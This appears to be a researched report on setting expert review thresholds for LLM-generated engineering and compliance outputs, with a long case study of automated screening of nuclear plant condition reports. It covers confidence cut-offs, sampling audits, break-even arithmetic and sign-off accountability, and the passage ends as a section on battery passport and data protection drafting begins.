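# Expert Review Thresholds for LLM-Assisted Engineering Documentation

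## What a review threshold decides

Engineering organisations rely on documents such as data sheets, test certificates, standards and bids. Many now use large language models (LLMs) to read these documents and draft text based on them. A review threshold is the rule that determines which of the model's outputs an expert must approve before anyone uses them. It can be a written policy or a numeric software setting. An organisation that has never discussed one still has a threshold in practice, because only some outputs reach an expert.

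Take an invented case. A company is buying valves for a line that runs at 300°F and needs a rating of at least 200 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure). A supplier sends a 40-page data package. An LLM reads it and produces three outputs:

| Output | What the LLM wrote |
|---|---|
| Pressure rating | 170 psig |
| Draft answer to the compliance requirement | Does not comply: 170 psig is below the required 200 psig |
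| Proposed decision | Reject the supplier |

The valve is in fact good enough. The package lists ratings by temperature, and the LLM used the row for 500°F instead of the row for 300°F, which gives 215 psig. These are real figures from the American valve standard ASME B16.34, reproduced in *Machine-interpretable Engineering Design Standards for Valve Specification* (Gjerver, Frostad and colleagues, 2025). For one common group of stainless steels, the rating of a Class 150 valve falls from 275 psig at up to 100°F to 170 psig at 500°F.

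An expert should review the rejection before it is sent, since it is the one of the three outputs that leaves the organization. The expert should start by checking the rating against the table, which takes a minute. An expert who sees only the rejection and the draft answer will find the reasoning sound, because 170 is less than 200, and will miss the mistake, which is visible only when the table is open.

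In the reverse case, the line runs at 500°F, but the LLM takes 275 psig from the top row. It drafts an answer that the valve complies, and the company accepts the supplier. A wrongly rejected supplier has reason to complain, but nobody has reason to complain about a wrongly accepted valve until it leaks. A threshold that sends only rejections to an expert would therefore miss the more dangerous mistake.

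### Extraction and recommendation

The pressure rating is an extraction, an output that copies or restates a fact found in a source document. The rejection is a recommendation, an output that proposes a judgement or action. The draft compliance answer combines the two, since it restates a fact and then judges it against a requirement.

An expert can check an extraction against the source page. A recommendation also depends on things outside the package, such as who else sells the valve and whether the supplier could offer a higher class, and it can fail even when every fact in it is right. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) separates factual errors and omissions from advice beyond a tool's declared scope, and counts such advice as a failure even if the information is technically correct.

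Extractions need review because they are harder than they look. *Faithful and Complete LLM-Assisted Automated Construction of Hierarchical Hardware Knowledge Graphs* (2026) points out that a single table entry in a data sheet may contain a critical constraint, and that a model given the whole document at once may leave such details out. Its method splits the document into pieces and keeps the table headings attached, because a number means little without its row and column. Sometimes the fact is not in the package at all. Gjerver and colleagues count as many as 20 standards and data sheets for a single valve.

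An LLM returns something even when it lacks the knowledge, whereas a database with no matching record returns nothing, according to *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability for LLMs. Models sometimes hedge or decline to answer, but the tone of an answer doesn't reliably show whether the source supports it. In *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026), a model extracting data from invoices tended to fill any field the prompt named, whether or not the invoice clearly contained the value. About 26 percent of the extracted fields were wrong. The model was GPT-4o, which is now old, so this rate should not be applied to current systems.

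There is some evidence that work across several documents is harder than a narrow, well-defined task. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs on five tasks and found that performance depended strongly on the task. It used small models to classify short pieces of user feedback, but found them impractical for tracing links across long, mixed project documents. In practice, extraction and judgement quickly become hard to separate. In the gas-plant system of *Case Study* (2025), an LLM first tidies equipment tables taken from plant documents, then compares the equipment with the requirements of technical regulations.

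### What the rule can depend on

A threshold can take account of the chance that an output is wrong, the harm if someone acts on the error, whether the action can be undone, and whether a later step would catch the mistake. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's government guidance for companies whose AI systems act on their behalf, considers similar factors. It ties the chance of error to the complexity of the task and the system's freedom to choose its own steps, and it calls for human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It counts sending a message to an outside party as irreversible, so the rejection letter would need approval.

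People easily overrate later steps, which guard against an earlier error only if they check the source. IMDA gives the example of an invented stock figure that causes wrong orders further down a supply chain. An error in the valve rating carries through the two steps after it in the same way, because neither step checks the table.

Engineers in the aerospace, car and medical device industries have long combined such factors through failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the ways something can fail and ranks them. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts this method to AI systems. The adapted method scores each failure by severity, probability and exposure, and failures in the top two levels go to a person.

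When experts have time to review only a few outputs, the ease of fixing an error matters too. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a set of 720 answers, half of them deliberately wrong, and allowed review of one fifth. Ranking the answers by risk alone caught almost as many wrong ones as a ranking that also weighed impact and ease of correction. But the second ranking caught about 102 errors that the source evidence could directly correct, compared with 43 for risk alone. Fixed rules, rather than human reviewers, determined which errors counted as correctable. These were mostly wrong numbers and reversed directions, and in the breakdown by error type the second ranking sent none of the answers that overstated the scope of their evidence to review. It also left more of the severe errors in place. A weak recommendation is more like an overstated conclusion than a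 wrong number, so an engineering firm that used this ranking could correct its data and leave weak recommendations unreviewed.

### Three measures

Three quantities are useful for comparing thresholds. Review workload is the amount of expert checking a threshold requires, usually given as the share of outputs reviewed. Hours would be a better measure, since a pressure rating takes a minute to check and a supplier rejection may take an afternoon. Detection rate is the share of wrong outputs reaching a reviewer that the reviewer catches. Residual error rate is the share of all outputs that are still wrong when someone acts on them.

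Suppose an LLM produces 1,000 outputs and 100 are wrong. Under the review threshold, 300 outputs go to an expert, a workload of 30 percent. These include 80 of the wrong outputs, and the expert catches 60 of those 80, a detection rate of 75 percent. The other 40 wrong outputs go into use, a residual error rate of 4 percent. Twenty of them skipped review, and a better threshold might have sent them to the expert. The expert reviewed and approved the other 20, so changing the threshold would not help with those.

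Published studies often measure only the errors that skip review. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses the share of errors that a rule selects for review and the error rate among answers released without review. For a given set of answers and a fixed review workload, each number determines the other, so reporting both adds no information. Neither measures the errors that reviewers miss. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ask organisations either to measure how often their reviewers succeed or to state their assumption openly. Their method can then calculate the lowest reviewer performance at which the whole system still meets its target.

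### Four designs

The simplest design is to review everything. PwC Singapore does this with an LLM system that drafts sections of internal reports. According to IMDA, specialists treat each text as a first draft and check it before anyone relies on it. Because every output is reviewed, the residual error rate depends entirely on the detection rate. Detection is the design's weak point because the workload grows with every document, and reviewers who have approved a long run of correct outputs may slip into automation bias, accepting the next one without enough checking. If the queue is unranked, reviewers also spend as much time on trivial findings as on critical ones.

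A second design sets review by type of output. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, scored each kind of internal IT request by severity, reversibility and whether human review was realistic. Its AI agent handles 60 percent of requests alone, such as password resets. For another 30 percent, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes. The engineering equivalent would release extractions without review and hold recommendations for approval. This rule is easy to explain and enforce, but output type is only a rough guide to where the errors are. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026), an LLM decided from cancer patients' records when one line of treatment ended and the next began. Switches to a different class of drug made up 62.6 percent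 of the decisions but only 5.4 percent of the errors, while changes involving a transplant made up 8.7 percent of the decisions and 34 percent of the errors. Sorting by type of output would have put all these decisions in the same category. The wrong valve rating would also pass under this design, because it is an extraction.

A confidence threshold selects individual outputs for review when their scores fall below it. A confidence score is an estimate of how likely an output is to be right. The model can state one itself, or the system can repeat an extraction several times and count the matching answers, as *A Multi-Agent Human-LLM Collaborative Framework for Closed-Loop Scientific Literature Summarization* (2026) does. The score can be used as a probability only if it is well calibrated, meaning that outputs scored at 90 percent are right 90 percent of the time. Even a good score lets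 some errors through. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), setting aside the least confident fifth of 1,218 answers cut the error rate among the rest from 7.3 to 2.6 percent, but 25 wrong answers still passed.

A poor score does much worse. Kumar tried the model's stated confidence, the probabilities of its words, and agreement across five runs. With the cut-off at one half, all three let nearly everything through. Kumar attributes this to the many extraction errors that start in the document, such as in a blurred scan, which the model can transcribe with full confidence. A score that added image quality and a second, differently prompted reading did better, with 99.1 percent accuracy in its top band, though the test covered only 267 fields. Agreement across runs might also miss the valve error, since a model that picks the wrong row once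 may pick it all five times.

The quality of a model's confidence score can matter more than the model's accuracy. Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, which sells AI evaluation services, compared systems on audits of medical records. Two systems were right 72.8 and 72.5 percent of the time, but to reach a reliability target of 76 percent, one needed human review of 39.2 percent of cases and the other 29.6 percent. That target is far too low for valves. A confidence score does not measure the harm an error could cause, so a catalogue number and a pressure rating with the same score get the same treatment unless the organisation sets different cut-offs for them.

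The fourth design is a sampling audit, in which an expert checks a random share of the outputs that skipped review. This is a very inefficient way to remove errors. In a simulation with 136 patients, Oni and colleagues estimated how many cases clinicians would have to review to reduce the residual error rate to 5 percent. The share was 81.9 percent when cases were selected at random, 62.2 percent when selected by the model's own confidence, and 44.6 percent when selected by how often clinicians had overturned similar decisions. The simulation assumes that clinicians are always right, so real residual error rates would be higher. A small sample may also miss a rare, serious error, and an audit usually finds a mistake after someone has acted on it.

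Random checks are still worth having because the other partial designs leave some errors undetected. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) explains that a system that sends some answers to experts gets feedback only on those answers. A confident error that skips review therefore provides no evidence that the threshold is wrong. Zhou warns that a model's behaviour can also change when its provider updates it, with no visible change in the surrounding software. So organisations combine designs. Dayos audits a cross-section of its automatic tier biweekly, and *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026), on insurance documents, recommends periodic audits alongside a confidence cut-off of 0.7.

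### What a sign-off adds

Sign-off is a named person's recorded approval, by which that person accepts responsibility for the output. It can catch mistakes, but it can also assign responsibility without catching any. For example, an engineer with sixty supplier decisions to clear on a Friday afternoon might see 170 against 200 on the screen and press "approve". If the supplier was wrongly rejected, the engineer becomes responsible for that decision without having corrected it.

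Gjerver and colleagues encoded valve standards so that software can test a product against its specification. Such a check could catch the wrong row without making anyone responsible.

Several writers consider a signature like the engineer's unfair as well as ineffective. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a larger system fails, and gives the example of a nurse blamed for not catching a medical chatbot's bad advice. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) asks whether the person understood the situation and could practically have acted otherwise. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), most accounts of moral responsibility require a causal link to the event, sufficient knowledge and a degree of autonomy. The engineer's approval did cause the rejection, but the engineer lacked sufficient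 knowledge without the table, and perhaps lacked autonomy too, with sixty decisions due that day. A contract might still make the engineer liable.

Assigned responsibility still has value because the rejected supplier needs someone who can explain the decision and reverse it. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that writers on the subject often call for human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule. A sign-off that specifies these is worth having even if it catches few errors. To check whether it catches any, IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an output, since a low rate may mean rubber-stamping. A low rate may also mean that the outputs are good, so an independent check of approved outputs is needed to tell which.

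A reviewer's signature also covers only what the reviewer saw. In the example of 1,000 outputs, 20 wrong ones went into use without expert review. Chaturvedi and colleagues call choosing a cut-off for flagging doubtful answers an accountability decision, and want the reasons for it recorded. By that reasoning, whoever set the threshold is responsible for those 20.

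## Skipping review of nuclear condition reports above a confidence level

Nuclear plants were applying confidence thresholds to engineering text before LLMs were common. Plant staff write thousands of short reports a year about possible problems, and a committee of senior people sorts them by seriousness. By the summer of 2021, at least one US utility was letting software sort some of these reports without the committee. The software's rating of a problem's seriousness counts as a recommendation, which a cautious firm would hold for approval.

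EPRI's *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022) describes the method in detail. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit research body, hired Nuclearn to write the report. Nuclearn sells software for this job, and the report advises utilities to consider working with an experienced vendor. The report's arithmetic is easy to check, but Nuclearn has a commercial interest in its conclusion that automation is feasible. The report is also dated. The systems it describes are classifiers, models that pick a label from a fixed list and attach a probability to it. An LLM that writes out its answer does not provide such a probability by default.

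### How a plant sorts its condition reports

Nuclear plants must promptly identify and correct "conditions adverse to quality", and they run a corrective action program to do so. A typical US plant receives 10,000 or more entries a year. *CAP Intelligent Advisor*, a short note from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, describes condition reports on anything from a cracked sidewalk to a situation that might make the plant unsafe to operate.

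EPRI takes its definition of a condition adverse to quality from a US Department of Energy procedure. The term covers a deviation from a requirement, a deficiency, or any other condition that could harm health and safety, the environment, waste acceptance, facility operations or the facility's quality assurance program. Whether a condition qualifies depends on what it could lead to, so a slow drip from a safety pump may qualify even though a burst pipe in the canteen does not.

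The author's manager reviews each condition report first, mainly for accuracy and severity. The screening committee then decides whether the condition is adverse to quality, which group will own it, and what repairs or investigations should follow. A group of mid-level and senior managers usually reviews these decisions. At one plant in EPRI's survey, identified as Utility D, the committee had five or six members, met four times a week and drew on another 20 to 30 people. It screened about 9,000 reports a year for $1.01 million, or roughly $112 each.

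Much of the review work goes into condition reports that turn out to be minor. At the utility Xcel Energy, about three-quarters of reports describe conditions that are not adverse to quality, according to *Enhancing Economic Competitiveness*, a set of slides by Al Rashdan, Samselski and colleagues (2025). In *CAP Automation and Informed Inspection Preparation Project*, Alvey, Al Rashdan and Hodges (2021) presented data to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) from Exelon, another nuclear operator, where only 0.1 to 0.2 percent of reports counted as adverse. The two companies almost certainly applied the label differently, so a threshold tuned at one would be of little use at the other.

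The rarity of serious reports also makes accuracy alone a poor measure. On Exelon's data, a program that always answered "no issue" would be 99.8 percent accurate but would miss every serious report. EPRI recalls pilots that drew much interest for 90 percent accuracy on a question where always giving the same answer would have been 88 percent accurate.

In Exelon's design, the software estimated the probability that a report described a significant impact on the plant. Reports above 80 percent would go to the committee, those between 50 and 80 percent would go to the engineer in charge of the affected system, and those below 50 percent would go to no one. Alvey and colleagues chose to accept more false alarms to get fewer misses, because a miss could have regulatory consequences. On test data, their combined model missed 2 percent of real issues, and 20 percent of its alarms were false. A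 neural network alone had 3 percent false alarms but missed 6 percent of real issues.

The lower cut-off in that design needs care because nobody would read a report scored at 45 percent, which is almost as likely as not to matter if the score is a true probability. The low miss rate suggests that few reports of real issues score in that range, but a plant would have to check this against its own data before relying on it.

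Under EPRI's rule, a condition report skips the committee when the software's confidence in its label is high enough, whether the label is serious or minor. People may still review the report later. At a company EPRI calls Utility G, a report that skipped the committee went straight to the management review with its fields already filled in.

### Where the threshold breaks even

The threshold formula weighs two amounts of money. Releasing a correctly labelled report saves the cost of screening it by hand, which we can call V. Releasing a wrongly labelled one costs C, which covers relabelling it later and spending too much or too little effort on it in the meantime. If the software is right with probability p, the expected gain from releasing the report is:

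p × V − (1 − p) × C

The gain is zero when p equals C ÷ (C + V). A plant saves the most money by releasing reports above that level and sending the others to the committee.

In EPRI's example, V is $100 and C is $2,400, so the threshold is 2,400 ÷ 2,500, or 96 percent. Among 100 reports at 96 percent, the 96 correct ones save $9,600 and the four wrong ones cost $9,600. At 95 percent, the savings fall to $9,500 and the errors cost $12,000, a net loss of $2,500. Offsetting the cost of one error takes the savings from 24 correct reports, and at 95 percent there are only 19 correct reports per error.

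The formula applies to the least certain report that the plant releases, not to the average. Suppose a plant releases 900 reports on which the software is 99 percent accurate and another 100 on which it is 69 percent accurate. The average is 96 percent, but the plant gains $67,500 on the first group and loses the same amount on the second, so it saves nothing. EPRI's indicator of "automation accuracy" is an average over a sample of released reports, and according to EPRI's report, plants typically automate as much as they can while keeping that indicator above a minimum. With a minimum of 96 percent, such a plant could lose all its savings.

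The $100 is realistic, since Utility D paid about $112 per report. The $2,400 is an assumption, and the threshold depends heavily on it. It covers only direct costs. EPRI leaves out the loss of trust and the trouble with regulators that many errors could bring, because it expects plants to tune their systems so that neither occurs. The formula also treats both kinds of error alike, although labelling a minor report as adverse wastes an investigation and labelling an adverse one as minor may leave a fault in a safety system. If labelling an adverse report as minor costs $100,000, the break-even point for releasing a report as minor rises to 99.9 percent. A plant could set a separate threshold for each kind of error. Utility G paid extra attention to the significance field because its team thought that releasing a single adverse condition as minor would badly damage the project.

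### Several decisions in one report

Screening a condition report takes several decisions, and the chance of getting all of them right falls quickly as their number grows. If software is 95 percent accurate on each field, it will get every field right in about 86 percent of reports with three fields (0.95³) and about 60 percent of reports with ten (0.95¹⁰).

This arithmetic assumes that errors in different fields are independent. If errors instead cluster in a few confusing reports, more of the others would be clean. A rough check against Utility D's figures supports the assumption, at least at that plant. Its software was 96.9 percent accurate on priority and 83.1 percent on severity, so independent errors would leave both fields right in 80.5 percent of reports. The actual figure was 80.0 percent. For the earlier pilot, the same calculation gives 62.8 percent, and the actual figure was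 62.1 percent.

To keep 96 percent of reports free of any error, software that fills in ten fields needs about 99.6 percent accuracy on each. Few of the systems in EPRI's survey came near that on even one field. But a plant may not need every report to be error-free. Utility G's software chose the responsible group from about 325 possibilities, and if it picks the wrong maintenance team, that team can pass the report on. EPRI suggests tolerating small errors of this kind, and possibly not even tracking them. But if software labels a significant problem as minor, the report may never reach anyone who would notice the mistake.

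EPRI therefore recommends automating the least dangerous decisions first. Its list starts with trend codes, the labels plants use to count similar problems over time. Screening for significance comes after two kinds of regulatory review in which software can pick out reports for closer study.

### Starting above the optimum

EPRI advises against starting at the break-even point because the formula needs well-calibrated scores. It says the scores are "almost always miscalibrated" because real condition reports differ from the training data. One common cause of miscalibration is overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples. Its scores then move towards 0 and 100 percent, and it produces more answers that are both confident and wrong.

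In the $100 and $2,400 example, releasing a report at a true accuracy of 93 percent loses $75 on average, and holding one back at 99 percent forgoes the same amount. In money alone, then, a threshold three points too low is no worse than one three points too high. The case for starting with a strict threshold is that scores tend to be overconfident and that the formula leaves out some of the harm from errors. One visible mistake can destroy trust in the system and draw the regulator's attention, even if savings elsewhere exceed the financial loss.

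The recommended path has five stages. The plant first agrees on the data, the decisions to automate and the errors it will accept. It then tests models on past reports. In the third stage, the software makes recommendations but the committee still decides every case, so each change the committee makes is evidence about the software's accuracy. The plant then lets a small share of reports skip committee review, and raises that share as evidence builds up.

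Utility G ran its software as an adviser for a trial period before letting about 10 percent of reports bypass the committee. EPRI's report gives the length of the trial as about one year in one chapter and as fall 2019 to summer 2021 in another. A plant can also write rules that override the software's confidence score. EPRI's examples are reports that mention safety culture and reports by auditors, which a plant may want people to read regardless of the score.

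### Watching what skips the committee

EPRI relies mainly on a sampling audit to find errors among the reports that skip the committee. The system sends a random share of the reports it would have released to ordinary screening and compares the results. The reviewers do not know which reports are in the sample, so they have no reason to take extra care with them. The plant would learn nothing about the software's accuracy if it sampled no reports, and the software would be only advisory if it sampled all of them. EPRI recommends a long-run rate of 5 to 10 percent, with higher rates for new systems and after large changes.

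Checking a 5 percent sample of the reports released without review is enough to notice a system going badly wrong, but not to rule out rare errors. Utility G handled about 20,000 reports a year and later released about 20 percent of them, or 4,000, so the sample would be 200 reports. If 1 percent of the released reports were wrong, a year's sample would have a 13 percent chance of containing no errors. If one in 1,000 were wrong, the chance would be 82 percent. Finding rare, serious errors requires sampling more heavily where they could occur, or looking for them in some other way.

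Even reviewers who don't know they are in an audit may simply agree with the software if they can see its answers. During the trial at Utility G, the committee saw reports with those answers already filled in. An audit tests accuracy better if reviewers record their own answers before seeing the software's.

Random samples are also slow to reveal a sudden change. If a plant renames "Mechanical Maintenance B" as "Valve Maintenance One", a committee member adapts at once, but a model may start to make mistakes with high confidence because it has never seen the new name. EPRI therefore recommends a separate anomaly detection program that compares each new report with the training data and sends unfamiliar ones to the committee. When a plant changes its own rules, such as which systems count as safety-related, it can raise the threshold and the sampling rate until it has new examples to train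 the model on.

For failures that these measures miss, the report recommends an emergency stop that ends automation and returns all condition reports to the committee. This works only if the plant still has a committee with the skills and time to review them.

When the plant retrains the model, it must leave the software's own decisions out of the training data. Otherwise, the next model will learn the previous model's mistakes as if a person had confirmed them, and it will grow more confident in them. But leaving those decisions out also removes most of the easy reports, which distorts the data. The audit sample helps because it supplies human decisions on reports that would otherwise have skipped review. At a 5 percent sampling rate, each sampled report represents 20 such reports and should have a weight of 20 in training.

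Equipment inspection software avoids the retraining problem by not changing. EPRI Journal (2025) describes a model that makes a first pass through inspection data and flags about 3 percent of it for analysts. The model stays frozen after qualification, so the version in use is the one that passed the tests. A model that screens condition reports can't stay frozen for long, because the plant's procedures and departments keep changing. The plant has to establish the model's accuracy again after each retraining.

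Someone also has to be accountable for the threshold. EPRI wants the system to record the threshold in force, the exact model, the available labels and the input data for every released report, so that an auditor can reconstruct the decision. Its sample chart of duties lists an accountable party for retraining, stopping and updating the model. For changing the threshold, the chart lists the corrective action team as "responsible" but nobody as accountable. Elsewhere EPRI gives that team sole responsibility for the system's results, but this still doesn't identify a person. A released report has no sign-off unless the plant decides whose approval the threshold represents.

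### The committee's own errors

Screening committees make mistakes, so EPRI argues that managers who tell the builders of these systems they can't accept any risk of a wrong report already accept some. It estimates that manual screening is 95 to 99 percent accurate on most decisions, but calls this figure anecdotal. In another chapter, it puts the error rate at 1 to 2 percent for very important fields and at 25 percent or more for trend codes. At 98 percent accuracy, a committee that screens 10,000 reports a year gets a given field wrong on 200 of them, and a rule that allows no automated errors would leave those 200 errors in place.

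The committee's errors also lower the threshold, because EPRI counts the expected cost of a human mistake as part of what the plant saves by automating. If the committee is wrong 2 percent of the time at $2,400 per error, that adds $48 to the $100 saving, and the break-even point falls from 96 to about 94 percent.

There are two reasons to be wary of this adjustment. First, the software releases the reports with the highest confidence scores, and people probably find many of those easy too. A committee that is 98 percent accurate overall may be nearly perfect on routine reports, so a fair comparison would use only the reports that the software would release. Second, committee members make different mistakes from one another, whereas a model that misinterprets one kind of report will get every report of that kind wrong until someone notices.

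The human error rate also limits what an audit can show. If the reviewers are wrong in 1 or 2 percent of cases, a disagreement between them and the software does not prove that the software is wrong. A plant that needs better than 98 or 99 percent accuracy would need a second, independent reviewer to settle the disagreements. The report includes no controlled comparison of committees and software, so its benchmark is a weak basis for setting a numerical threshold, though it is a good reason not to demand perfection.

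### What utilities had automated by 2022

EPRI's survey covers eight utilities and one national laboratory, which the report leaves unnamed.

| Utility | Position in the survey |
|---|---|
| A | Software for one type of regulatory equipment review in use since late 2019; pilot of condition screening due in early 2022 |
| D | Software labels every report; since August 2020, people review its labels by exception |
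| E | Pilot reached about 79 percent accuracy; not automated |
| G | About 20 percent of reports fully automated; trend codes 100 percent automated |
| H | Planning a first version for 2022 |
| B, C, F | No response and no public material |

One utility out of eight, Utility G, reported letting a fifth of its condition reports skip the screening committee, and said it had kept 100 percent accuracy on severity. That is impressive if someone checked, but EPRI found no specific quality control methods at any utility. Most projects, it says, relied on people to review almost all the software's output during ordinary screening. For reports that skip this screening, a record of no errors may only mean that no later step found one.

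Utility D's arrangement was riskier than its description suggests. Its software was wrong about severity in roughly one report in six, or about 1,500 reports a year. Under review by exception, people step in when a label looks wrong to them. The plant also dropped the committee meeting and two rounds of pre-screening. Whether the residual error rate was acceptable depended on how many of the errors the remaining reviewers noticed, and the survey gives no detection rate. Stopping the software in an emergency would also have been awkward, because the plant would have had to bring the meeting back.

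Utility E built its pilot with its own data scientists and stopped when the accuracy was too low. EPRI lists in-house teams, hand-written rules and the wrong measures of success among the things that gave mixed results. However, a vendor has an obvious reason to criticize in-house teams, and Utility G, the survey's most advanced case, used an in-house team.

According to the survey, there was also no utility monitoring its system as a core piece of software, although the entry for Utility A lists monitoring as in place for the equipment review. EPRI's report recommended the full set of safeguards, but none of the eight utilities had shown that strict thresholds, blind samples and monitoring work together in practice.

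### Reports from 2025 and 2026

Public evidence on this use of AI has grown slowly since then. Two of the NRC's three industry sessions in 2021 included a talk on automating corrective action programs, according to the agendas in NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. In 2025 and 2026, industry talks were more often about searching documents, drafting licence applications and assisting engineers. Idaho National Laboratory's *Technology Deployment Plan for Emerging Technologies in Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) lists corrective action automation under recent research progress, but not among its examples of current industry use. The latest public figure for the share of reports that skip the committee seems to be Utility G's 20 percent.

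In the most informative newer case, Xcel uses the software to add review. Before each NRC inspection, Xcel's staff check their own corrective action program. They used to draw 20 reports at random from about 10,000 and check whether the committee had classified them correctly. They rarely found a problem. This is expected, because even if 1 percent of the reports were misclassified, a sample of 20 would include none of them about four times out of five.

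For the new method, Xcel used MIRACLE, a tool from Idaho National Laboratory that gives each condition report a score for whether it is adverse to quality. The laboratory trained the model on reports from before the inspection period and ran it on the whole period. The team then took the reports that the committee had called minor and the software had called adverse, sorted them by confidence and investigated those at the top. Al Rashdan and colleagues give the overall agreement:

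| | Software: adverse | Software: not adverse |
|---|---|---|
| Committee: adverse | 16% | 7% |
| Committee: not adverse | 3% | 74% |

Xcel reviewed as many reports as before and was much more successful at finding issues. It found a few, and staff had corrected the underlying problem in those cases anyway. It found more false alarms than real issues, even among the reports where the software's confidence was highest. Some of the false alarms only added information about a problem already on record.

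The same table shows what could have happened if the software had replaced the committee. The software called 81 percent of reports not adverse, but the committee had called some of those adverse, amounting to 7 percent of all reports. If the plant had released every report that the software called not adverse, nearly 9 percent of those released would have been adverse by the committee's judgment. The software would have missed 30 percent of all the conditions that the committee called adverse. The committee may have been too cautious in some of these cases, and a strict threshold would have held many of them back. But the false alarms at high confidence suggest that the scores might not separate right from wrong answers well enough to set a threshold.

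MIRACLE's earlier results suggest that each plant needs its own evidence. Alvey and colleagues trained a model on each of two utilities' data and tested each model on the other utility's reports. At the first utility, the local model scored 84 percent and the other utility's model scored 75 percent. At the second, the scores were 90 and 77 percent. A model trained on both utilities' data did at least as well as the local models, so sharing data helps. But a plant still can't rely on a threshold that a vendor has tested only elsewhere.

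Other parts of the plant now use LLMs too. *Nuclear Industry Use of AI* (Slider and Voelsing, 2025) describes hundreds of uses across all departments, with people validating the results and making the decisions. This is more cautious than Utility G's arrangement, though the newer models are far more capable than Utility G's classifiers. Idaho National Laboratory (2026) reported that LLMs still fell short of the desired performance in interpreting regulatory documents and drafting licence amendment requests.

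The regulator has left the choice of threshold to the plants. The NRC's page on AI, last reviewed in November 2026, calls the existing framework "generally sufficient" and says that some areas may need more guidance, but it mentions no rule for screening condition reports. (The page uses the term "super intelligence" because an executive order of September 2026 had the agency replace "artificial intelligence", as NRC's *Super Intelligence* explains.) Slider and Voelsing's trade association points out that many current uses, such as administrative tasks, lie outside NRC requirements. Screening is administrative work, but it is also how a plant meets its duty to correct adverse conditions, and EPRI treats it as a regulated process. Inspectors follow an NRC procedure to check it, and their samples can include problems from a plant's own audits. An inspector could therefore be the first to tell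 a plant that its software mislabels reports.

### Measured and projected savings

Most savings figures for condition screening are projections. Al Rashdan, Giraud and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Scalable Methods to Automate Manual Work Management Activities Using Artificial Intelligence* that screening costs $1.53 million per reactor unit per year and that AI could save $0.88 million of that. They split the work into small steps, estimated the staff time for each and judged which steps AI could take over. Screening accounts for only about 6 percent of the savings they project for all work management. Most of the rest comes from planning, where they expect AI to save 99 percent of the cost. Classification, which screening relies on, is closer to ready than the reviewing and drafting functions with the largest projected savings.

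Vendors give simpler figures. Nuclearn's *Backlogs are risk* assumes 40 reports a day, 15 minutes to screen each one and 50 percent automation, which would save about 1,800 hours a year. That automation rate is two and a half times the one Utility G had reached. In *MIRACLE*, a page offering licences for the tool, Krome, Al Rashdan and colleagues promise savings equal to several full-time staff and performance 5 percent better than other products, but they do not name the products or the measure.

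Utility D's figure seems to be a target rather than a measurement. According to EPRI, the software cut the cost of screening a report from about $112 to $13. But the plant paid $125,000 a year for the software, or about $14 for each of its 9,000 reports, so the $13 seems to be little more than the software fee and to exclude the cost of the people who still reviewed the labels. The survey also says that the plant "hopes to realize" an 85 percent reduction.

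Utilities have observed more modest results. Utility G automated a fifth of its screening and all its trend coding, but the survey gives no figure for savings in hours or dollars. Utility G's first tool for trend codes ran in a separate web application, so staff had to copy the answers across by hand. This cancelled much of the benefit, and some staff kept coding without the tool. Xcel improved its success rate in finding misclassified reports. Its old self-assessment took about ten people one week, or 400 hours, but the slides give no figure for the new one.

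Reported gains from drafting with LLMs are larger. The utility Vistra, in the same set of slides as Xcel, reports time savings of 10 to 60 percent, based on a business-case analysis of a sample of documents. Idaho National Laboratory's *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026) reports a gain of about 50 percent over manual authoring, but notes that technical precision and traceability could improve. These figures measure gains in producing text and are little help in deciding how much expert review a plant could safely drop.

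ScottMadden's *AI in Nuclear Operations* counts more than 60 AI deployments at US nuclear operators, about 60 percent of which are in active use with no quantified benefit. ScottMadden, a consultancy that sells help with this problem, argues that plants should ask whether every condition report still needs to reach the screening committee, rather than how to make the committee faster.

A manager who has promised a quick return has a financial reason to lower the confidence threshold, whatever the audits show about accuracy. EPRI estimates that automated screening costs $520,000 to set up and $50,000 a year to maintain. If skipping review saves $100 per report, a plant the size of Utility D would save $180,000 a year by releasing 20 percent of its reports without review, before the cost of errors, and the system would pay for itself in four years. At 50 percent, it would take about 16 months.

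## Which compliance questions language models answer reliably

An LLM that drafts a compliance answer writes free text, whereas the software that screens condition reports picks a label from a fixed list. One LLM answer often covers several questions. For the valve that must hold 200 psig at 300°F, a complete answer states whether the requirement applies to that valve, whether the valve meets it, and which table and row prove it. If LLMs reliably answered some kinds of question correctly, an organisation could release those answers and send the others to an expert, without needing a confidence score.

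In studies from 2025 and 2026, the type of question predicted fairly well how much an LLM's answers varied and how often they left something out, but it was a weaker predictor of whether the answers were right.

### Fixed templates and open-ended assessments

EU law requires battery passports and data protection impact assessments, which differ sharply in structure. A battery passport is a digital record of a battery's materials, carbon footprint and performance, and an industry association has published a template for the materials section. A data protection impact assessment describes how an organisation will use personal data and the risks this creates for people. The law lists four things the assessment must contain but sets no format.

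Bücheler, Watson and Richards (2026), in *From Regulation to Implementation*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three small open models draft both documents. They wrote prompts at four levels of detail. The least detailed did not specify which fields or sections the document needed. One level added the text of the regulation, and another added extraction rules or a plain-language summary. The most detailed supplied the full battery template, or a list of 21 required items for the assessment. They ran each prompt 20 times on each model, producing 800 outputs.

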